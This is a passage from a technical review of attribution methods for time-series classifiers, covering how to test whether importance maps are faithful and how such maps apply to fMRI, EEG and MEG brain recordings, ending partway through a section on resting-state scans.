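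Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) designed *TimeSHAP* for fraud detection, where a bank customer's history can be very long. It scores recent events individually and treats all older events as one unit. To choose where to divide them, it splits the history into an older and a newer part and computes a Shapley value for each, which takes only four runs of the model per split. The newer part starts with only the latest event, and the split moves back one event at a time until the older part's score falls below a threshold.

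Researchers tested TimeSHAP on a model that detects account takeovers by criminals. In sequences the model flagged as fraud, TimeSHAP could group all but the last 10% of events. The most recent event accounted for 41% of the score on average, so explaining that event alone would have missed more than half of the score. Fraud analysts recognised the highlighted sequence of enrolment, login and then transaction as a typical takeover. TimeSHAP also gave high scores to the client's age, and a later audit confirmed that the model raised more false alarms for older clients.

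TimeSHAP groups older events together when their total contribution to the score is below a threshold. This assumes that distant events matter little, which is reasonable for recurrent networks that forget. But if one old event adds 5 to the score and another subtracts 5, their total is 0 and TimeSHAP groups them, even though each had a large effect.

LIMESegment, by Sivill and Flach (2022), divides the series into segments whose borders depend on the data, then measures how the classifier responds when whole segments change. This avoids cutting an obvious event in two, but it assumes that the model's evidence begins and ends where the signal visibly changes. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *GRAIL* that a standard method for finding such changes depends only on the signal, not on the model. A slow trend may have no clear borders, and a steady rhythm may come out as one long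 segment even if the model uses only its last few seconds.

### Named regions of a heartbeat

GRAIL, from October 2026, uses borders that experts already agree on. Cardiologists divide a heartbeat into the P wave, when the upper chambers activate; the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the lower chambers activate; and the T wave, when the lower chambers recover. GRAIL treats each region as a unit and describes it with a few features, such as its average level, slope and roughness, and the height and position of its peak.

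To remove a feature, GRAIL first samples a new value for it from a reference group, by default normal heartbeats. A generator then produces a smooth random curve that has the new value, keeps the region's other features and connects to the signal on both sides. The new heartbeat should look like a real recording, unlike one with a flat line in place of the QRS complex. Finally, GRAIL runs the classifier on the new heartbeat.

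GRAIL divides the credit using *Owen values*. Shapley values average over every order in which features can enter, while Owen values average over only the orders that keep a region's features together. With two QRS features and one T-wave feature, there are six orders, and Owen values leave out the two in which the T-wave feature comes between the QRS features. The scores of a region's features then add up to the Shapley value the region would get as a single unit.

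One example is a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The QRS complex scored +5.70 in log-odds, meaning it multiplied the odds of this diagnosis by about 300. Its raised level, 4.9 standard deviations above normal, accounted for +4.16 of that score. This is a useful answer to a question about duration because the level is a property of a whole stretch of signal.

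Over 40 abnormal beats, the QRS complex had an average attribution of +5.07. The six quiet stretches between the waves came second with +3.42, but only when all six were added together. None averaged more than +0.89 alone. How important these stretches look therefore depends on whether one counts them together or separately.

GRAIL also spreads each region's score over its time steps, using a separate occlusion procedure. When Menadjiev and colleagues replaced this procedure with other methods, including an even spread, the highlighted time steps changed but the region scores and measured faithfulness did not.

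To test faithfulness, they removed units and measured how well the size of each unit's score predicted the change in the model's output, with 1 as a perfect result. They removed the units once with GRAIL's own generator and once with a cruder splice that can leave an unrealistic recording.

| Method | Synthetic, generator | Synthetic, splice | ECG, generator | ECG, splice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL, regions given | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
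| GRAIL, regions discovered | 0.774 | −0.086 | 0.496 | 0.191 |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | −0.268 | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.517 |
| TimeSHAP | −0.303 | 0.550 | 0.591 | 0.440 |
| LIMESegment | −0.290 | 0.541 | 0.507 | 0.304 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |

On the synthetic data, both versions of GRAIL rank highest with the generator and lowest with the splice. Menadjiev and colleagues explain that the older methods do well with the splice because they remove evidence in a similar way, but GRAIL has the same advantage with its own generator. They also write that GRAIL still wins on real data with the splice, but their results do not support this. With the splice, GRAIL is behind WindowSHAP on the ECG data and comes first on none of the six datasets.

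The generator's test is preferable if its replacements are realistic, which depends on how good the generator is. The researchers' checks show that it fits the synthetic data worst, and GRAIL has its largest lead over the older methods on that data. The ECG result with the generator is therefore better evidence. Even there, the score falls from 0.828 to 0.496 when GRAIL has to find the regions itself, so much of its success depends on cardiologists having already named the parts of a heartbeat.

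GRAIL can also score evidence that isn't tied to a time step, such as a patient's age. In a test on thickening of the heart muscle, age scored higher than every region of the heartbeat in 62.5% of cases.

### Concepts instead of time steps

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that even a good explanation after the fact is not enough. A doctor understands "onset of tachycardia", when the heart begins to race, but can do little with "timestep 47". They want the model itself to work with such concepts, a property they call *semantic alignment*. For example, a model that predicts equipment failure would first estimate overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear, then predict the failure from those estimates. An engineer could correct a wrong estimate and see the later ones change.

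This requires the concepts to keep their meaning as the model carries them forward in time. De Felice and colleagues therefore propose training the model on labels for both present and future values of the concepts. Such labels are expensive, but they argue that language models can supply some of them and that experts need not label every step.

Their critics' other main objection is that the restriction makes models less accurate. De Felice and colleagues reply that concept-based models have matched the accuracy of ordinary ones, citing mostly work on static data and a language model. They admit that accuracy may suffer if the list of concepts is incomplete. Adding a path around the concepts can recover accuracy, but the explanation is then incomplete because it leaves out the evidence that takes that path.

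I expect the proposal to work well for monitoring in a hospital or a factory, where experts know what they are looking for. It suits neuroscientists less, because the pattern that separates two tasks may be one that nobody has named yet.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* takes the opposite route and looks for concepts inside a model that already exists. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns from which it can rebuild a model's internal numbers, using only a few patterns at a time. In this version, each pattern involves a small set of clinical variables and up to four "islands" in time. An island is a bell-shaped window with a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$:

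$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

An island centred on hour 20 with a width of 3 hours has a weight of 1 at hour 20, 0.61 at hour 23 and 0.14 at hour 26. A second network then selects the islands that matter for a given patient's prediction.

On four of five intensive care models, removing the readings this method ranked highest changed the predictions more than removing those chosen by any other method. On the fifth, it did much worse than integrated gradients. Without the restriction to a few variables, the method's faithfulness score fell by 58 to 75%. Removing the islands and the grouping of variables by organ system made the patterns much harder to read but hardly changed the score, so there is little sign that the islands make the explanation more accurate.

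The patterns' labels also matter. One language model labelled each pattern, and another, acting as judge, ranked explanations based on the labelled patterns above those based on integrated gradients. Without the labels, the patterns no longer clearly beat scores for single cells.

A named pattern can still mean different things in different recordings. A fast heartbeat, for example, is normal during exercise but worrying at rest. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the whole recording influence which stretches become units. It learns a set of short patterns and a summary of the recording's context, and the summary determines how much weight each match between a pattern and a stretch gets. It then uses the original classifier to compute Shapley values for the stretches with the strongest matches.

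On synthetic data where identical patterns mattered only in some contexts, CoLaX had an average AUPRC of 0.888, against 0.637 with fixed weights that ignored context. On ECG recordings, it scored only slightly higher than ShapeX, an earlier method based on short patterns (0.741 against 0.723), and ShapeX did better on the separate measures of precision and recall.

CoLaX uses context to choose which stretches of the series to score. It leaves everything outside those stretches, including the context, unchanged in every comparison and gives it a relevance of zero. The map can therefore show a spike but omit the slow trend that determines whether the spike is alarming.

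### Patterns that cross the borders

Attribution to units chosen in advance can miss evidence that lies between them. Cardiologists measure the PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, because a long interval can mean that the electrical signal is travelling too slowly through the heart. A classifier might use this interval and ignore the shapes of the P wave and the QRS complex.

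GRAIL redraws each region within its existing borders, so the interval between the P wave and the QRS complex stays nearly the same in every altered heartbeat. The output of a classifier that relies on this interval would hardly change, and every region would score close to zero. The scores would still add up correctly, because the starting output would already include the interval's effect. If an analyst instead replaced whole waves with a flat line, removing either wave would destroy the interval, and the scores would be split between the two waves. A cardiologist would then look for abnormalities in their shapes.

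Scores for single cells avoid borders between units, but they break the interval into even smaller pieces. An analyst can shift the borders or change the length of the units and see whether the important stretch stays in the same place. If it moves with the borders, its position results from the choice of units. This check requires a new set of runs for every choice and helps only with patterns that fit inside at least one of the units tried.

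## How to test whether a map points to the right moments

Moving the borders of the units shows whether a stretch's importance depends on how the analyst divided the recording, but not whether the classifier used that stretch. Looking at the map rarely settles this, because people find time series much less intuitive than text, which *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes as the basic problem in explaining time series classifiers.

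For some patterns, experts can judge whether a map highlights the right moments. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect right bundle branch block (a delay in the heart's electrical signal) from ECGs. Four attribution methods gave clearly different maps for the same recording and network. The Shapley map highlighted one compact region, which matches a feature cardiologists use for this diagnosis. This match makes the map convincing, but the network might have used something else.

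Even in text, people can misjudge which words a classifier relies on. In a collection of newsgroup posts, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) shows a post in which LRP marked the name as relevant and a human annotator did not. LRP was right to mark it if the classifier did learn that association.

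### Planted text

Poerner and colleagues therefore built tests that need no annotators. They split documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into *hybrid documents*. A classifier labelled each hybrid. An attribution method scored a hit if the word it ranked most relevant came from a document whose true label matched the classifier's.

In a second test, a network read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The most relevant word should be the verb's subject. The table gives the share of hits for LSTMs and the result on 188 newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words.

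| Method | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Words marked by people | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| LRP | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion of one word | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| L2 norm of the gradients | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own method, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on fragments of up to six words. It does best on topic classification, where a short phrase is often enough, but does poorly on verbs whose subject is far away. Always choosing the word just before the verb would score 0.66. A method that passes a test with local evidence can therefore still fail when the evidence is distant.

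The reference answers are also imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" already suggests a plural verb. Poerner and colleagues argue that these flaws make the absolute scores unreliable but still allow comparisons between methods.

An analyst could splice brain recordings together in the same way, but recordings lack the natural borders that sentences have, so each join could create a sudden jump that the classifier might react to. Most researchers who work with time series instead plant a signal in an artificial background.

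### Planted signals

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, offers a shared software tool for such tests, because research teams had each been writing their own. It creates a series as

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{n} + \mathbf{f}$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is a background, such as noise or a seasonal cycle, and $\mathbf{f}$ is a pattern that differs between the classes and is zero outside a known window. The tool then compares a map with that window in several ways. The pointing game asks only whether the highest score is inside the window, while relevance mass accuracy is the share of all relevance inside it. A map with its highest score inside the window but 80% of its relevance outside would pass the pointing game and get only 0.2 for relevance mass.

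A researcher who plants a signal knows where it is, but the model may use information from elsewhere. Baer warns that the procedure can leave accidental clues outside the planted window. Suppose each series is noise with a variance of 1, and a researcher raises a window covering 40% of it by 1 in one class and by 2 in the other. The researcher then rescales each series to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, as is common. The larger step adds more variance, so rescaling shrinks the noise more. Outside the window, the standard deviation of the noise is now about 0.90 in the first class and 0.71 in the second. A network could learn to tell the classes apart from stretches that supposedly contain no evidence, and a correct map of that network would fail the test.

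A network may also need only part of the planted signal. Turbé and colleagues criticise the 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues for this, because a constant shift often marks the class. The synthetic data from Turbé and colleagues are harder to classify with a simple average. Two randomly chosen channels each contain a 100-step burst of faster waves, and the label depends on the sum of the two frequencies. A network must use both channels, but it can still estimate a frequency from part of a burst.

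Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, recreated these data with 8 channels and 500 steps, so 5% of the cells were informative. They measured average precision, which was 0.05 for a random map. For a transformer called ConvTran, approximate Shapley values scored 0.19 and occlusion scored 0.37. When the methods gave one score to each chunk of 25 to 100 steps, average precision rose to 0.46 for both, and the time needed to compute the Shapley values fell from 6.3 hours to about 7 minutes. Part of the improvement in precision may come from the test's design, because the planted bursts are also solid blocks.

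A benchmark from September 2026 tries to base the right answer on the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish between the features that determine the label in the data and the features that influence the model. They build inputs from separate components $S_j$ and define the true importance of each as

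$$g_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \setminus S_j)$$

where $\mathbf{x} \setminus S_j$ is the input without that component. Since the data are synthetic, they can remove a component without leaving an unnatural gap. They report significant limitations in all nine methods they tested, on images, tables and time series.

This solves the problem of a model that ignores the planted signal, but the formula is equivalent to occluding a whole component, so two redundant components both get a true importance of zero. A Shapley method that divides the credit between them would count as wrong. The benchmark also treats a time series as a single channel, so it can't test whether a method finds the right channel at the right moment.

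Overlap with planted signals is still a standard measure for new methods. In the tests of CoLaX, from November 2026, an explanation counts as better the more closely it matches the planted signals.

### Masking the highest-ranked cells

The right moments are rarely known for real recordings, so researchers usually replace the highest-ranked cells and measure how much the model's output changes. The output may change because the replacement removed evidence the model used, or because the altered recording is unlike its training data. For example, replacing scattered cells of a smooth channel with random numbers creates sharp jumps. A classifier that relies on fast activity may react strongly to these jumps, wherever they are.

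Turbé and colleagues tried to keep unfamiliar noise from lowering the classifier's score by training it on damaged recordings. They replaced a random share of each series, up to 80%, with noise in blocks of up to seven time steps. They then tested the maps with the same kind of noise. Because the classifier had already learned to cope with this noise, they attributed any drop in its score to lost information.

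One study compared six methods on three kinds of network and three datasets. Approximate Shapley values came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations. KernelSHAP, an approximation that needs less computation, did worse than a random ranking in four of them. The size of the scores was unreliable for every method. A cell with a relevance of 0.1, out of a total of 1, did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. Such a map can support the claim that step 12 mattered more than step 30, but not that it mattered twice as much.

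The solution is also incomplete because training removes blocks at random, while the test removes the cells that the map ranks highest. A network may have been trained on many ECGs with random gaps but none with every QRS complex missing and everything else intact. Serramazza and colleagues object, more practically, that the test requires a special training procedure and so excludes existing classifiers.

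When the test was run on four classifiers trained without added noise, all four began to give every recording the same label as more cells were replaced with noise. The methods' scores became almost equal. For one network, every method scored between 0.367 and 0.380, and a random map scored 0.371.

Other fillers produced clearer rankings, but those rankings did not always agree. The following scores are for ConvTran on recordings of people doing a shoulder exercise, and higher scores are better. Feature permutation is a form of occlusion that uses values from other recordings.

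| Method | Standard noise | Noise matched to each channel and step | Noise matched to the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Shapley values | 0.871 | 0.549 | 0.674 |
| Occlusion | 0.776 | 0.608 | 0.699 |
| Feature permutation | 0.653 | 0.654 | 0.633 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.681 | 0.484 | 0.656 |
| Random map | 0.522 | 0.289 | 0.565 |

A different method scores best with each filler. Serramazza and colleagues average the results over up to six fillers, after discarding those for which the methods don't beat a random map by at least 15%. Averaging makes the ranking less dependent on any one filler, but the discarding removes the results least favourable to attribution methods. Readers should be told if a method beats random with only two of six fillers. Serramazza and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of filler is still an open problem.

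### Retraining without the highest-ranked cells

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the highest-ranked cells from both the training and the test recordings, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Gaps in the test recordings are no longer unusual input, because the new model was trained on recordings with similar gaps.

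Retraining means that the test evaluates a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose steps 10 and 40 both reveal the class, and the original network uses only step 10. A correct map marks step 10. When that step is removed and the network is retrained, the new network learns to use step 40 and is just as accurate, so the correct map appears worthless. Turbé and colleagues conclude that retraining mainly reveals properties of the data, such as how much of the information is redundant.

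*TimeSliver* does the reverse and retrains on only the highest-ranked time points, because the evidence in a time series is often spread over many steps. This avoids the failure just described, since step 10 alone is enough to train an accurate classifier. But a map that wrongly marks step 40 would also pass this test.

Retraining can also create a clue that wasn't in the recordings. A map explains one predicted class, so the gaps made from it may fall in different places for different classes. The new network can then learn the label from where the gaps are, much like the signalling problem with learned masks.

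These faults matter less if the analyst wants to know where the data contain information. If a new classifier can distinguish two tasks using only steps 12 to 18, those steps contain evidence, provided the analyst chose them without looking at the test recordings and used the same steps for every recording.

### When removed cells cancel out

Masking several cells at once creates another problem if some support the prediction and others oppose it. Suppose a model gives a class a probability of 0.57, which is 0.50 plus the contributions of four cells:

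| Cell | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

One map correctly ranks A and B highest. Removing both leaves the probability at 0.57, so the map's ranking seems wrong. A worse map ranks C and D highest. Removing those lowers the probability to 0.50, so the test scores the worse map higher.

The test that Jang and colleagues used for TIMING avoids this, because it removes the cells one at a time and adds up the changes. If $F$ is the vector of class probabilities and $X_k^{\uparrow}$ is the recording without its $k$ highest-ranked cells, the *cumulative prediction difference* (CPD) is

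$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(X_k^{\uparrow}) - F(X_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\rVert_1$$

In the example, removing A changes the probability by 0.20, and then removing B changes it back by 0.20. Each change counts twice because there are two classes, so the better map scores 0.80 and the worse one 0.14. The *cumulative prediction preservation* (CPP) uses the same sum but removes the lowest-ranked cells first, so a lower score is better. Here the better map scores 0.14 and the worse one 0.80.

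The change of measure reverses some rankings on the MIMIC-III hospital records, where the model predicts death:

| Method | Share of predictions unchanged after masking 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 cells (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

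Extrmask does better than unsigned integrated gradients with ordinary masking but much worse with CPD. The two rows for integrated gradients use the same scores and differ only in whether cells that oppose the prediction can rank near the top.

Jang and colleagues warn that a signed method can inflate its CPD by alternating between positive and negative cells. Suppose a model starts at a probability of 0.5, and six cells contribute to its log-odds, three of them +3 and three −3. Removing the three positive cells first takes the probability from 0.5 to almost 0, and then removing the negative ones brings it back, for a total change of 1.0. Alternating between the two kinds moves the probability between 0.5 and 0.05 six times, for a total of 2.7, although both orders remove the same six cells. Jang and colleagues therefore say that methods should not use the signs to choose the order in which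 cells are removed.

CPD also inherits the main problem of masking. It adds up every movement of the output, including those that come from strange inputs.

CPD and planted signals can also rank methods differently. On a simulated dataset in which the important channel switches over time, Extrmask matched the planted signal better than integrated gradients did. Its areas under the precision and recall curves were 0.98 and 0.75, compared with 0.92 and 0.43 for integrated gradients. But integrated gradients had the higher CPD, at 0.196 against 0.174. Jang and colleagues put more weight on CPD because the model may not have used the planted cells. Their preference is reasonable, but we can't tell from this result alone which method described the model better.

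### Results that depend on the class

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) directly compared planted signals with masking. They made eight datasets of noisy series with 150 steps and one channel. Each series contained a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend at a random position. The two classes had the same shape, but in class 1 it was either twice as high or twice as long as in class 0.

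The experiments used gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion to explain the predictions of two kinds of network. One test measured how well the scores identified the time window containing the planted signal. The other, a masking test, replaced as many time steps as the signal was long, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up, and compared the model's confidence after each.

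The maps scored better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets on the planted test, but better for class 0 in six on the masking test. For example, with occlusion on one network and sine waves of different heights, the planted scores were 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1, while the masking scores, with zeros as the filler, were 0.56 and 0.23. Within each class, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a map that located the signal well was hardly more likely than another to do well under masking.

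Part of the reason may be that a classifier has a default label for damaged series, as Serramazza and colleagues observed with noise. If the default is class 1, masking a class 1 series in either order changes the prediction little, so even a perfect map gets a low score. Masking a class 0 series can change the prediction more.

Baer and colleagues also note that their planted test scores a map on whether it covers the whole window, although a network may need only the window's edges. This would explain why both measures gave low scores for level shifts, where the attribution methods tended to mark the points of change. They studied only simple series with one channel, but the disagreement is worrying because it appears even in such simple data.

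An average score can hide differences between classes and between recordings. For example, corrupting the moments that one method highlights may lower the model's score moderately in every recording, while corrupting those that another highlights may lower it sharply in a few. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore extends the curves of Turbé and colleagues by examining how the drops are distributed around their average.

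### Six measures and no overall winner

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, widened the comparison to six properties of a map:

| Property | What a good map does |
|---|---|
| Sanity | Changes when random weights replace the trained ones |
| Faithfulness | Gives high scores to inputs whose removal affects the prediction |
| Sensitivity | Differs between the most and least likely classes |
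| Robustness | Stays similar after a tiny change to the input |
| Stability | Looks similar for recordings of the same class |
| Localisation | Falls within the labelled stretch, if there is one |

Löffler and colleagues ran 729 experiments with nine attribution methods. The six measures they used to evaluate the methods were nearly uncorrelated, and no method did best on all of them. They take this as a reason to use all six. But low correlation alone doesn't show that each measure is useful, since one that returned random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the others.

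One test of faithfulness replaces the highest-ranked time points individually, and another replaces a connected stretch around the highest score. Methods that did well on the first test often did poorly on the second. This matters for claims about timing because a method can find influential points without finding the interval that contains the evidence.

In the sanity test, the maps from LRP and two other methods often changed little after the researchers randomised the network's weights. Such a map may reflect the shape of the recording more than what the network has learned. LRP did well in the tests by Poerner and colleagues, but those used text and different networks, so a good result in one setting doesn't carry over to another.

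Löffler and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and sanity first, because a stable and well-placed map is of little use if it doesn't depend on the model. Neither check is sufficient. A random map passes the sanity test because two random maps look different. On one dataset, a random map also scored 0.57 for faithfulness, which they consider a reason to doubt the other scores.

### Testing a claim about timing

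Suppose an analyst wants to claim that a classifier relied mainly on steps 12 to 18 of a 43-step recording. A quick first check is to randomise the network's weights and recompute the map. If the new map still highlights those steps, the original map is not evidence about the trained network.

The analyst can then add a known pattern to real recordings at early, middle and late positions, train the same kind of network and check whether the map highlights the pattern at each position. Because they still have the original recordings, they can remove the pattern exactly, without filler values, to confirm that the network uses it. Varying the position would also reveal a method that always favours the last few steps.

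This shows that the method can work on such data, not that it worked on the original classifier. To test the latter, the analyst should replace steps 12 to 18 in the original recordings and see whether the effect differs from replacing other seven-step stretches. Scattered cells would be a poor comparison because their neighbours contain much of the same information. The analyst should use at least two fillers with different weaknesses and report results separately for each class. If the map has positive and negative scores, the analyst should remove supporting and opposing evidence separately. *TimeSliver* does this by also masking the points that count most against the prediction, which should raise the probability of the predicted class.

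The analyst can also keep only steps 12 to 18 and replace everything else. If the prediction stays the same both in this test and when those steps are removed, the evidence is redundant, and the analyst can claim that the steps were sufficient but not that the classifier needed them. The analyst should also choose the interval on one set of recordings and test it on another, because the most striking of many intervals will stand out somewhat by chance.

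Suppose a map marks steps 12 to 18 as important. If removing those steps has no more effect on the prediction than removing most other stretches, and keeping only those steps doesn't preserve the prediction, the analyst should drop the claim that they are important, however sensible the map looks.

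## Localising importance in time in fMRI, EEG and MEG

If a classifier passes these checks and did rely on steps 12 to 18 of a brain recording, a neuroscientist still has to work out what the brain was doing at that time. When people look at pictures, the timing of the evidence shows how soon brain activity begins to differ between pictures, which helps to order the stages of vision. In a psychiatric disorder, timing might reveal brief abnormal states that disappear in an average over the whole scan. Timing can also expose a classifier that responds to the wrong event, such as an on-screen instruction instead of the mental task that follows it.

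### What each scanner can time

fMRI follows blood flow, which lags behind the neurons. Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models*, put the strongest response at 5 to 10 seconds after neural activity begins. The scanner they relied on, that of the Human Connectome Project, records the whole brain every 0.72 seconds, so step 12 begins about 8 seconds into a recording. The signal at step 12 therefore mostly reflects what the brain did between 2 seconds before the recording started and 3 seconds after.

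An analyst can shift an fMRI importance map back by a few seconds to allow for the lag in the blood's response, but this doesn't remove the blur. The response to a brief event rises and falls over ten seconds or more, so the responses to two events 2 seconds apart largely overlap. The lag also differs between brain regions and between people. If the blood takes 5 seconds to respond in region A and 7 in region B, a map can show A before B even though B's neurons fired a second earlier.

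EEG has no such lag, and neither does magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with sensors around the head. Both can take a reading every few milliseconds, but they are weaker at locating activity because each sensor picks up a mixture of sources. Filtering out fast activity while preparing the data can also blur the timing, because it spreads a sharp event over the neighbouring time steps. Some common filters spread it backwards as well as forwards in time.

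The design of the experiment matters as much as the scanner. In a task with many trials, "two seconds after the picture appeared" means the same thing in every trial, so researchers can average the maps to cancel out much of the noise. In a resting scan, volunteers lie still without a task, so the second minute of one person's scan does not correspond to the second minute of another's. If every patient had one abnormal burst at a different moment, the average map would be nearly flat.

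### DeepLight reads one brain image at a time

Thomas and colleagues built DeepLight, an early application of LRP to an LSTM that processes fMRI data. DeepLight takes a single volume (the three-dimensional image of the brain at one time step) and cuts it into horizontal slices. The LSTM processes the slices in order, once from the bottom up and once from the top down, so it runs along a spatial axis rather than the time axis. LRP then divides the prediction among the volume's voxels, the small cubes that make up the image.

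The data came from 100 volunteers who looked at pictures of body parts, faces, places or tools in blocks of 25 seconds. After training on data from 70 of them, DeepLight correctly classified 68.3% of the volumes from the other 30, where guessing would give 25%. A standard method that examines small clusters of voxels reached 60%, and a linear model of the whole brain reached 48%. For faces, DeepLight's maps highlighted part of the right fusiform gyrus, a region known to respond to faces.

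Accuracy rose to about 80% in the middle and later parts of a block, as expected given the lag. For the brain maps, the researchers used only correctly classified volumes from 5 to 15 seconds after the start of a block. This is a sensible way to find regions, but the volumes were chosen using the expected timing, so the averaged map isn't evidence of when a region became active.

Lining up the maps of successive volumes still gives a time axis, and Thomas and colleagues studied how the maps vary over time. But each map explains a different prediction, so if a voxel has a relevance of 2 at 6 seconds and 3 at 12 seconds, these values aren't 40% and 60% of a single decision. DeepLight also can't detect a rise or fall across several volumes, so its maps can't show such changes as evidence.

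### Telling 118 pictures apart with MEG

Csaky, van Es and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable many-class decoding for MEG*, used a model that takes a whole trial as input at once. Fifteen people saw each of 118 pictures 30 times while 306 MEG channels recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained a linear model for each person to identify the picture from the first 500 milliseconds after it appeared. They then used *permutation feature importance*, shuffling the values among the channels only within a 100-millisecond window and measuring how far accuracy fell. They repeated this, moving the window in steps of 10 milliseconds.

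Accuracy fell most when the shuffled window was centred near 150 milliseconds. The traditional approach trains a separate decoder on each window, and those decoders were most accurate at 150 to 160 milliseconds. The agreement is reassuring because the two approaches fail in different ways. Shuffling can miss redundant evidence and can give the model unnatural input. A separate decoder avoids both problems, but it shows only that a window contains information, not that a model of the whole trial uses it.

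The separate decoders also covered the half-second after the picture disappeared. They had a second, smaller peak at 650 to 660 milliseconds, 150 to 160 milliseconds after the picture disappeared, and Csaky and colleagues attribute it to the brain's reaction to the disappearance. Someone who saw the curve without knowing when the picture disappeared could easily mistake this peak for a late stage of recognition.

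The width of the window limits how precisely the peak can be timed. A window centred on 150 milliseconds covers 100 to 200 milliseconds, so the peak can't establish the order of two stages 30 milliseconds apart. Wider windows made the separate decoders more accurate, but they also distorted the curve and moved its peak. To localise importance by sensor as well as in time, the researchers shuffled small groups of neighbouring sensors. Only sensors over the visual areas had the characteristic time course, and the effect weakened with distance from them.

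### An arrow instead of an imagined movement

*Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* (Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) is the clearest case of a map revealing that a classifier relied on the wrong event. The paper studies brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands. In the usual training task, an arrow points left or right, the user imagines moving that hand, and a classifier has to tell from the EEG which hand it was. Imagined movement weakens certain rhythms over the opposite side of the motor cortex for as long as the person keeps imagining. The arrow also causes a brief visual response, but an interface can't use this in daily life, where no arrow tells the user what to do.

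The researchers trained each classifier twice, on windows of equal length, one beginning when the arrow appeared and the other half a second later. They used recordings from 85 people in one dataset and 54 in another, and tested each classifier on people whose recordings were not in its training data. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the window included the arrow's appearance.

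| Classifier | 85 people | 54 people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet, a convolutional network | +12.6 | +5.4 |
| REVE, a transformer pretrained on EEG | +8.9 | +5.3 |
| CSP+LDA, a standard linear method | −3.2 | −3.3 |

CSP+LDA averages the strength of the signal over the whole window, so it can't use the timing of a brief response. As is usual for this method, the researchers also gave it only frequencies from 8 to 30 Hz, which removes most of the slow visual response.

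Saliency maps show which time steps and electrodes gave the deep networks their advantage. For DeepConvNet on the larger dataset, importance peaked 0.19 seconds after the arrow appeared, and a single time step held 0.62% of the total, compared with 0.1% if importance were spread evenly over the 1,000 steps. The most important electrodes were P3 and P4, at the back of the head. With the later window, importance spread over the whole trial, and the most important electrodes were C3 and C4, which lie over the motor cortex. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave similar results.

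The researchers averaged each map over electrodes to get the time profile and over time to get the electrode profile, so neither profile shows that P3 and P4 mattered specifically at 0.19 seconds. They filled much of this gap without a classifier, by averaging the raw EEG over trials. The visual response at these electrodes differed between left and right arrows at about 0.2 seconds. In the smaller dataset, a difference appeared at about 0.1 seconds. The difference was also larger in people whose accuracy depended more on the arrow.

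Knowing which electrodes were involved did not solve the problem. When the researchers removed P3, P4 and the electrode between them, including the arrow still raised DeepConvNet's accuracy from 75.1% to 84.3%. They attribute this to source mixing, which spreads the visual response to the remaining electrodes. Only the later window helped, and it may not remove the problem completely, because in the larger dataset the arrow stayed on the screen for 1.25 seconds and people may have kept attending to one side.

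REVE's time profiles had peaks about one second apart with every attribution method. Trocellier and colleagues suggest that this is because REVE cuts the EEG into one-second pieces before processing it. A neuroscientist who didn't know how REVE works might have mistaken these peaks for a one-second rhythm in the brain.

### Brief bursts of relevance in resting scans

Resting scans have no arrow or picture to check a map against. Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, nevertheless used them to look for brief signs of three disorders. They trained a separate classifier for each disorder to tell patients from controls:

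| Disorder | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 160 | 151 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 186 | 186 |
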